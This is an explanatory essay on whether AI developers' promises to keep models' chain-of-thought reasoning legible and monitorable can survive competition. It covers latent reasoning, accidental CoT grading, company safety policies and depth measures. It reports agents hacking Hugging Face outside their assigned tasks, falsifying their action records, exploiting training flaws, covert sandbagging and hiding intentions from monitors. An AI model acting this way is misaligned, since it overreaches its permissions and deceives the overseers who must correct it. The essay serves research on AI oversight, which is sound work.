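# Can a developer's promise to keep AI reasoning legible be trusted when rivals may not follow?

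## Why developers read their models' reasoning, and how that ability can be lost

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. The text of those steps is its chain of thought (CoT). Most current models write it in ordinary language, and the companies that train them (developers) have people, or more often other models, read it to detect misbehaviour. This practice is called CoT monitoring. A model's monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell what the model is doing or intends from what it can see.

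CoT monitoring depends on legible reasoning, meaning text that people can read and that reflects how the model reached its result. Some developers have promised to keep their models' reasoning legible, but a rival that lets its models reason in unreadable form may gain speed, capability or lower costs. Whether such a promise can hold depends first on why the reasoning appears in text and what could make it stop.

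### How a transformer comes to reason in text

Nearly all frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, are transformers. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them up through a stack of layers, each of which processes the numbers further. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The top layer yields the next token, which the model adds to the text before starting again from the bottom layer.

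Within this process, a layer can use the results of the layers beneath it, including their results for earlier tokens, but a result from near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of steps, each needing the result of the one before, has to pass through the text. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing and the model has 100 layers. The model can't finish the plan in a single pass, so it has to write down a partial result and read it back as input to continue, and a reader can catch the plan along the way.

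The argument so far shows that information goes through the text, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle use familiar words with private meanings. The first stage of training mostly prevents this, because the model learns to predict huge quantities of human writing and so comes to use words much as people do. Researchers call this the natural-language prior. Korbak and colleagues combined the two points into the externalised reasoning property: on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, have since proposed a measure of how far a model can compute before it must write out intermediate steps.

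Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. In its simplest form, the developer rewards correct final answers and does not grade the reasoning. This makes the chain of thought more revealing than the answer, because training discourages answers that show an intention to cheat but puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, where that intention may still appear.

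Models also write out reasoning on tasks they could complete without it. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguished the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and thought it unclear how much the success of chain-of-thought monitoring depended on each. Monitoring is less reliable if it depends on propensity, which a modest change in training could remove, than if it depends on necessity, which lasts as long as the task is too hard to do without text.

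### What monitors and investigators do with the text

A CoT monitor is usually an automated system that reads a model's reasoning together with its actions and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues cite blatant cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their own training. The reasoning can also reveal that a model has recognised it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

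Reading a model's reasoning after the fact also matters, as a large incident in July 2026 showed. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps.) OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied mainly on the messages the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

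The messages and actions showed the investigators what had happened, and they read the chains of thought to learn why. They found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and had joined it anyway, mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Some agents had also tried to falsify the record of their actions, and were often open about this in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues were not sure why the agents took so little interest in disguising their reasoning. One of their guesses was that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so its models have had little reason to treat that text as something a scorer reads.

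Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to hand most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Still, Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, said the job was easier partly because the reasoning was in natural language, and warned that future models may reason largely or wholly in their internal numbers.

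In its own review, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The evidence was already in the text, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the use of its models for internal coding and paid less attention to research workloads such as this evaluation. Since then the company has given chains of thought much more scrutiny, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its monitors now look for signs of misbehavior such as deception, sabotage and data theft, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.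 The company made that estimate knowing what to look for, but it still suggests that legible reasoning improves safety only if someone monitors it.

### How legibility can be lost

A promise can bind a developer only on matters it decides. Developers plainly choose some losses of legibility, others are by-products of making models more capable, and several fall in between.

The clearest decision affecting legibility is the choice of design. In latent reasoning, a model carries its thinking forward as internal numbers instead of writing it down. In the extreme form, often called neuralese, a result is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. A more moderate design is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times before producing text. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its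 two middle layers three times, for a total of eight layers of processing. Such a model's unwritten reasoning is no longer than that of an ordinary eight-layer model. The concern is that developers can easily add more repetitions, and with enough of them the model would have little need for text.

Developers have a commercial reason to let models reason in raw numbers instead of text. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that recurrent depth can draw more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model, and relays a press report that OpenAI used it in its Astra model. However, each extra loop uses computing power that could have gone to more written reasoning, and models learn to reason partly from human text, which has no examples of reasoning in raw numbers. Research may remove these obstacles. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the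 effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) raises the related danger that agents might communicate with one another in the same unreadable form. A developer settles these design choices before training starts, which makes them a good subject for a promise.

Developers also decide during training whether to put optimisation pressure on the CoT, which means rewarding a model, directly or indirectly, for how its reasoning text looks. They might reward reasoning that is short, tidy or free of offensive content. The model may then learn to produce that kind of text without changing the computation behind its decisions. But training the reasoning might also make a model reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues wanted more research on the trade-off.

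Pressure can also arise by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders, the models that score other models' work, had been able to see the chains of thought in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI tested for damage and found none it could measure. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern, but tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the models had still learned to leave worrying things out of their reasoning, such as a goal of gaining power. Developers decide whether to search for such accidents and whether to publish what they find. OpenAI found its error by building a tool that scans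 for it.

Training puts some pressure on a model's reasoning even if the developer never shows that reasoning to a grader. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can also affect the reasoning. A new model may also inherit habits from an older one if the developer trains it on the older model's output. Redwood Research considered it very plausible that these two effects matter more than the accidents, and cautioned outside campaigners against focusing too much on a an on training the chain of thought.

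Drift is harder to classify as a developer's choice. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning leads to a right answer, readable or not, and as developers put more computing power into it, the text may move away from ordinary English. The text may also stay fluent but become less honest. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "RL's a Hell of a Drug", cited research in which models produced more self-justifying reasoning, and fooled monitors more often, as their real incentives moved away from their stated values. A developer can in principle choose how much reinforcement learning to do, but this training is a main source of recent progress, so promising to hold it back would be close to giving up on competing.

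No-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning, grows as a side effect of building better models. As models do more in a single pass, fewer dangerous tasks will require them to write anything down. This can matter even if the number of layers rises little. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* shows that openly available models have gained little depth in recent years, but depth only limits how long the unwritten reasoning can be, and a better-trained model may do more within the same limit. More capable models may also work out that someone is monitoring them and learn to disguise what they write. A developer cannot sensibly promise that none of this will happen, but it can promise to measure the change, publish the result, and hold back a model whose reasoning has become too hard to monitor.

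### The 2025 position paper

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. It is significant partly because its authors include researchers at the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as people from the UK AI Security Institute, universities and independent safety groups.

They asked frontier developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents issued with new models), and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. A developer that went ahead with a design whose reasoning people could not monitor should record that decision in the system card.

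None of this was a pledge. The paper states that it represents the views of its individual authors and not necessarily those of their employers, and its recommendations leave each developer free to decide that something else matters more. It also warns that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods. This argument is serious, and any promise has to leave room for it, but it also gives a developer under pressure a respectable reason to change course.

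The industry's own version, published six months later, is no firmer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning and avoid training that text to "look nice", in both cases "all else equal". All else is not equal when a rival is gaining from an unreadable design, and the recommendation gives no guidance on how much a developer should be willing to lose.

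### Who benefits, who pays and who can tell

The safety benefit of legible reasoning extends well beyond the developer that provides it. For example, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 had no part in training or running them. But a developer that keeps its promise puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, because it gives up extra performance or a cheaper model that its rivals remain free to pursue. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that commercial pressure could end developers' ability to read their models' reasoning.

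Outsiders can hardly tell which developers are keeping the promise. Developers treat the design of their models and the scale of their training as trade secrets. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading, the amount of reinforcement learning involved was central to judging the damage, but OpenAI's staff could not publish it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had unusually good access, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty snippets of raw reasoning. Some of this secrecy helps keep reasoning legible. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that developers publish raw chains of thought, because a developer that expects the public to read them has a motive to clean them up. Customers and rivals therefore cannot check the raw reasoning themselves, and a developer could move some way towards unreadable reasoning before anyone outside noticed.

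## What developers have promised, and how similar promises have fared

Outsiders see little of how a developer trains its models, so they often have to start with the wording of its promises. They can ask what a promise covers, which models it applies to, how long it lasts, what exceptions it allows, and who decides whether the developer has kept it.

A promise about legible reasoning can cover one or more of these:

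- a training practice, such as never rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks
- a design, such as a cap on how much computing a model does between written tokens
- a measured outcome, such as a minimum score on a test of monitorability
- disclosure, such as publishing the results of that test whatever they are.

A developer can keep a promise about training while its models become harder to monitor for other reasons. If it promised only to disclose results, it can report worse ones every year without breaking that promise. A promise about outcomes protects the public most directly, but it makes the developer answerable for changes it does not fully control.

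The other four questions matter most once the promise becomes hard to keep. A promise about released models, for example, does not cover a model still under evaluation, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A promise with no end date commits a developer to very little if the developer can rewrite it overnight.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's firmest promise concerns training. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which the company published in March 2026, refers to its "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" of its frontier reasoning models. OpenAI gave no end date or exceptions, and named no outside party to judge whether it complies. It also did not define a frontier model, which matters because frontier models can inherit habits from smaller models that the promise may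 not cover.

The most important word in the promise is "directly", because it excludes the indirect pressure that comes from training a model's answers. The promise also does not restrict the model's design. The line between direct and indirect pressure is becoming harder to draw. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company had "strived to maintain" a rule against supervising the reasoning process. But models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. A promise of this kind therefore needs to list which kinds of text count as chain of thought. Otherwise a developer could grade a note from one agent to another and still claim that it had left the reasoning alone.

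OpenAI believes it kept the promise when training Astra, which it released in September 2026. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of chains of thought, but it also reported that chain-of-thought monitorability had decreased substantially compared with earlier models. If both statements are correct, keeping the promise was not enough to preserve monitorability.

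Some of OpenAI's other statements are too vague to break. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company said it planned to use its new tests to "inform future modeling and data decisions". In its *Safety overview* (2026), it described preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research programme. OpenAI could see poor test results, release the model anyway, and still truthfully say that the results had informed its decision. It did something close to this with Astra, which it released despite the decline, on the grounds that Astra had done better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of whether a model respects security and safety restrictions.

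The Astra system card contains a promise about an outcome. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning new evidence that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in its training.

OpenAI did not give the limit in the system card or specify which test would show that a model had crossed it. The choice of test matters because OpenAI could have reported either a decline or an improvement for Astra, depending on which monitor it chose. A monitor that read only the chain of thought generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, while a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better.

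The promise also concerns monitoring in general. OpenAI stated that it might maintain monitorability by means other than legible reasoning, such as reading patterns in the model's internal numbers (activation monitoring) or getting models to report their own misbehaviour (confessions). A future model could therefore reason entirely in unreadable form without breaking the promise, as long as OpenAI judged its other monitors good enough.

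The promise has other gaps. The word "further" sets the baseline at Astra, after the decline had already happened. "Accept" could refer to training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. OpenAI alone would decide whether new evidence satisfied the exception. It planned to share more about its approach in the following months, but outsiders could hardly prove a breach of the promise as it stood in September.

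### A version that outsiders could check

Much of what a stricter promise needs already exists. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests, with code for calculating the score. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that a monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's promise could then read as follows, with the numbers and dates as placeholders:

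> Before OpenAI uses or releases any model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it will test how well a monitor that sees only the model's inputs and chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. It will use the published tests and a private set held by a named outside evaluator. It will run the model at the reasoning settings its users will get, and use the same monitor that it used for Astra. If the model scores more than 0.05 below Astra on either set, OpenAI will not use it internally or release it unless the outside evaluator confirms in writing that another monitoring method detects at least as much misbehaviour on the same tests. OpenAI will publish the scores, and any such confirmation, within 30 days of first using the model. This promise lasts until the end of 2028. OpenAI may weaken it only with six months' public notice, and never for a model already in training.

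The reasoning settings determine whether this promise would catch the kind of decline that OpenAI saw in Astra. Most of that decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap closed. A developer could therefore keep a promise based only on equal-length comparisons even if its model had largely stopped writing down its reasoning.

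The promise specifies a monitor because a more capable one could raise the score even if the reasoning were no clearer. It requires private tests because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on tests anyone can download. It also covers internal use, where a new model may act for weeks before the public hears of it.

Korbak and colleagues worried that firm commitments to the chain of thought could hinder better safety methods. The exception is meant to address that concern by letting OpenAI move to activation monitoring if it first convinces someone outside the company.

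As models become better behaved, they may misbehave too rarely in tests to give a reliable score, as OpenAI acknowledged when it introduced the tests. The company already declines to report some Astra results that rest on fewer than three positive cases. The promise would need a fallback so that a developer couldn't escape the limit because its tests no longer gave reliable scores. The fallback could be tests in which the evaluator instructs the model to misbehave, or tests of whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning on ordinary problems.

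The choice of baseline is a policy decision. If the promise used Sol's scores instead of Astra's, Astra itself might fail. OpenAI would be unlikely to agree to that baseline after releasing Astra, which is a reason to set such limits before a decline.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is mostly about disclosure where it touches on legible reasoning. For AI systems that might commit sabotage, the company plans to issue regular Risk Reports describing those systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. For more advanced systems that could automate AI research, it also plans to keep central records of its critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour. Anthropic could do all of this with a model whose reasoning nobody could read,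 as long as it described the problem honestly.

Outside reviewers could draw attention to such a problem. Under the policy, Anthropic will in certain circumstances ask them to comment publicly on its Risk Reports. The policy lets them publish their concerns but not confidential details, such as model architecture. A reviewer who learned that a new model used recurrent depth could presumably warn that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, but not explain why.

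It is less clear what other leading developers have promised. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 position paper on monitorability, but as individuals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard against deceptive models. The company recognised that it would need other safeguards once models could reason dangerously in ways it could not monitor. The plan was to use legible reasoning while it lasted, and it did not oblige the company to preserve it.

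In September, Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI, publicly called for the main American developers and three or four leading Chinese companies to test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Such tests might reveal that a model's reasoning had become unreadable, but the reported proposal did not commit xAI or anyone else to keeping it readable.

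Some Chinese developers show their models' full chains of thought, which most of their American rivals do not. OpenAI used two of these models, one from DeepSeek and one called Kimi K2 Thinking, as comparisons in its own monitorability tests. Showing the full reasoning lets outsiders check a model for themselves, but it does not commit the developer to doing the same with its next model.

DeepSeek's training also shows why a promise has to specify what it covers. The company's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes rewarding the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to make the reasoning easier to read. The same reward would break OpenAI's promise about training. One developer could train its model to keep the reasoning readable while another avoids any such training and sees the reasoning become harder to read, and both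 could claim to protect legibility.

A customer or regulator who needs a promise from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer to keep reasoning legible should therefore ask for its exact wording. Neither a signature on a research paper nor a model with visible reasoning amounts to such a promise.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take account of what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before using or releasing models with dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may relax these safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the change to its own safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep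 its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This clause could affect legible reasoning. OpenAI lists among Astra's safeguards a monitor that reads the model's chains of thought and actions. If a rival released an equally dangerous model without one, OpenAI might argue that the clause allowed it to weaken its own monitor. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival would not help much, because almost any monitoring is more protective than none.

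The clause does require OpenAI to announce the change, so a rival or regulator would at least know that the promise no longer held in its original form. More recently, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This suggests the company might hold back even if others did not, but OpenAI decides what is needed.

Anthropic's policy works the other way round: certain rival behaviour makes its obligations stricter. The company sets out three situations in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

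- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing what it calls a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has one or loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
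- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

These conditions do not cover the case that matters most for legible reasoning, when several developers are closely matched and one abandons it. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and could not say that all its competitors had strong safeguards. The commitment about better safeguards might still apply if another developer kept its models' reasoning legible, but only if Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. If illegible reasoning made models much cheaper or more capable, Anthropic probably could not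 meet that condition.

Anthropic stresses that it may still act cautiously in situations the appendix does not cover, and would strongly consider pausing. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies. This is a problem for any conditional commitment. A developer that cannot see how its rivals train their models may wrongly conclude that they have broken the bargain, or keep its own side after they have.

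### How Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the first version, published in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

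Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone. In remarks to Time that appear in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

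Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its own capability thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. One security standard it discussed would probably require help from national security agencies.

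These are reasonable arguments, and a pledge to pause requires a much greater sacrifice than a pledge to keep reasoning legible. Even so, the timing is discouraging. Anthropic gave up its pledge because it expected the sacrifice to become too great, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. A developer may therefore give up a promise to keep reasoning legible merely because it expects a rival to abandon legible reasoning, even if no rival has.

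The original pledge was also least specific about the safeguards that would have been hardest to adopt. Anthropic had defined the safeguards for its early levels in detail but left those for later levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. OpenAI's unspecified limit on the loss of monitoring has the same weakness. A developer that waits to set a limit until its models are close to it will have to choose the number when a strict one would be hardest to accept.

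Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed their security requirements to no longer include protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the risks involved did not require it. It may have been right, but outsiders had little time to object before the safeguards took effect.

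Anthropic did record these changes publicly. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose any revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The company made four more revisions between April and July 2026. This procedure makes changes visible but does little to slow them, since the company can publish a weaker promise and start relying on it the same day.

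Opinions differ on how much damage the rewrite did. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly giving up a commitment shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later. One of the people who first developed such policies recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an early goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A commitment did not have to be ironclad to do this, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own standard.

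Some evidence supports this more modest view of what promises can do. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. A promise that a company later rewrites can still improve the company's behaviour in the meantime, and even influence its rivals. But a rival deciding whether to give up a profitable design needs to know whether the promise will hold next year, and embarrassment alone does little to guarantee that it will.

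### Promises broken by mistake

Developers have also failed to keep chains of thought out of training when they meant to. Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company.

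Anthropic disclosed errors and limitations in its training and monitoring in a risk update it released with the model, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. How Anthropic discovered the exposure is less clear than in OpenAI's case.

OpenAI's accident more clearly broke a promise, because the company had publicly committed not to put direct pressure on chains of thought. The model involved, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was also the first for which OpenAI had promised to report chain-of-thought controllability.

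None of this suggests that either company was trying to gain an advantage. But an accident may weaken monitoring as much as a deliberate choice would, and the post about Anthropic's errors argued that the exposure significantly reduced confidence in Mythos Preview's reasoning as a guide to its intentions. Redwood Research was most concerned that the errors were repeated. A second accident is harder to attribute to bad luck and suggests that the company's checks were inadequate. Those checks will be under more strain as AI systems do more of the development work with less human supervision.

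A promise about training should therefore include a commitment to look for mistakes. A developer could commit to scanning every large training run for chains of thought that were exposed to training, publishing the share affected within a fixed time, and explaining how it found the problem. Rivals and regulators could then distinguish an accident from a gradual change of policy. If the developer promises only that it does not train on chains of thought, every accident breaks the promise, which gives the developer a reason not to look for accidents.

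### Promises kept, and promises that nobody could test

OpenAI kept its March 2026 promise to report chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability when it released Astra, even though the results were unflattering. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed instructions about how to write it only 16.1% of the time, while Astra did so 60.9% of the time. OpenAI also reported that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly in tests. A company interested only in appearances could have left out both results.

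OpenAI has also kept raw chains of thought out of public view since its first reasoning model. Pachocki said the main reason was to avoid pressure to make them presentable, and a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the text. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, but because it also protects the company's business, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if legibility and profit conflicted.

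Anthropic also kept some of its promises, though these were the ones that demanded relatively little of the company. It activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and has continued to improve them, with what it described as a reasonable burden on its operations. It still has a designated officer responsible for the policy, as the first version required.

Companies across the industry have been similarly uneven in keeping their commitments. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and transparency. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford examined how well 16 companies had followed them. They scored the companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, and gave credit only for behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed.

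The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some may have kept the promise without getting credit. Others may have done little, and the public could not tell the two groups apart. Companies keep a model's design and the text of its reasoning secret for similar reasons, so a legibility promise would probably be just as hard to score without some form of outside access.

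The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete that voluntary self-governance had failed in many ways, but that AI companies had largely avoided tempting but dangerous training techniques until OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in Astra. Lovely wants to stop companies from building AI that could replace people and has no obvious motive to flatter them, which makes the concession somewhat more credible.

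It is still hard to know how much of this was restraint. Lovely relied on a press report about Astra, and how far the model departed from earlier practice is in dispute. Outsiders also rarely learn which designs a developer has tried and rejected. Reasoning in raw numbers had practical drawbacks for years, so developers may have avoided it only because it did not work well enough. Better evidence would be a developer finding that an illegible design was cheaper or more capable, publishing the comparison, and still declining to use the design.

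## How to measure whether reasoning is still legible

Researchers use four main measures of whether a model's reasoning is still legible, and no single one is enough because each covers a different way that legibility can fail. They measure how much serial computation the model can do without readable intermediate steps (opaque serial depth), how well it performs tasks without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability), how well it can shape its chain of thought on instruction (CoT controllability), and what share of misbehaviour a monitor catches. The last is the most direct, and its result depends on whether the monitor is given the model's reasoning, its actions or both.

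### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Counting layers gives a rough answer, but engineers can divide the same computation into layers in different ways. The paper therefore counts elementary operations. It treats the model as a circuit of small units, each of which takes at most two numbers and does something simple with them, such as adding them. In words, the formula is:

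> opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all readable points, of the minimum, over all circuits that compute that point from earlier readable points, of the longest path through the circuit

In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens the model reads and writes. The length of the longest path is the number of operations that have to happen one after another, however many others run in parallel. The formula takes the minimum because a wasteful circuit could be longer than the task requires. The paper also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a table listing the right output for every possible input would make any model look shallow.

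The paper calculates the depth of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. The first layer needs two steps, a multiplication and a simple function. The second needs four: a multiplication, two steps of addition, and the function. The output needs three, so the total depth is 9.

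Nobody can find the shortest circuit for a large model, so published depth figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models, the bound is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The researchers also released a free tool that produces a bound in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher than those calculated carefully by hand.

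Layers are still convenient for comparing designs. The looped four-layer model described earlier, which runs layers 2 and 3 three times, has a depth of 1 + 2×3 + 1 = 8 layers. Redwood Research's version of the measure, which uses slightly different rules, includes a formula for converting layers to steps. Each layer of a standard transformer adds roughly 4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17 steps, where d is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers and S is the length of the text in tokens. If d is 4,096 and S is 131,072, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The four-layer model would have a depth of about 328 steps without the loops and 656 with them.

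Latent reasoning increases depth much more than loops do. If the model without loops writes 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, its depth stays at about 328, because the count restarts at every readable token. If it feeds its internal numbers back into the bottom layer 1,000 times, its depth rises to about 328,000. By Redwood Research's count, no openly available reasoning model exceeds 17,000. But even if loops only doubled depth, that would equal years of growth under ordinary designs.

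The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the information passed between steps is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable. A developer that chose its own definition of readable could report either number.

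Redwood Research proposed a rule to limit this freedom. A model's outputs count as readable if the model first learned to produce them from material people can understand, such as text or code. The developer must not then add new kinds of output or train the model to use the old ones to mean something else. With this rule, a developer can calculate depth before training starts, from the design and training plan alone.

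But under this rule, reasoning still counts as readable if it turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning. Depth also stays the same if a developer trains a model to do several written steps in a single pass, even though this leaves a monitor less to read. And a low depth doesn't show that the visible reasoning is honest or complete. The measure can also raise false alarms. Some long but very small computations give DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high depth for its number of layers, which Redwood Research regards as a flaw in its own definition of depth.

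### No-CoT capability

Two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they accomplish within that depth, so evaluators also test no-CoT capability directly. They give a model problems to answer without writing any working, and find out how hard the problems can get before it fails. They can express the result as a time horizon, the time a person would need for the hardest tasks the model can manage. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimated such horizons for frontier models.

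The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found a large jump in 2026 in models' ability to solve problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

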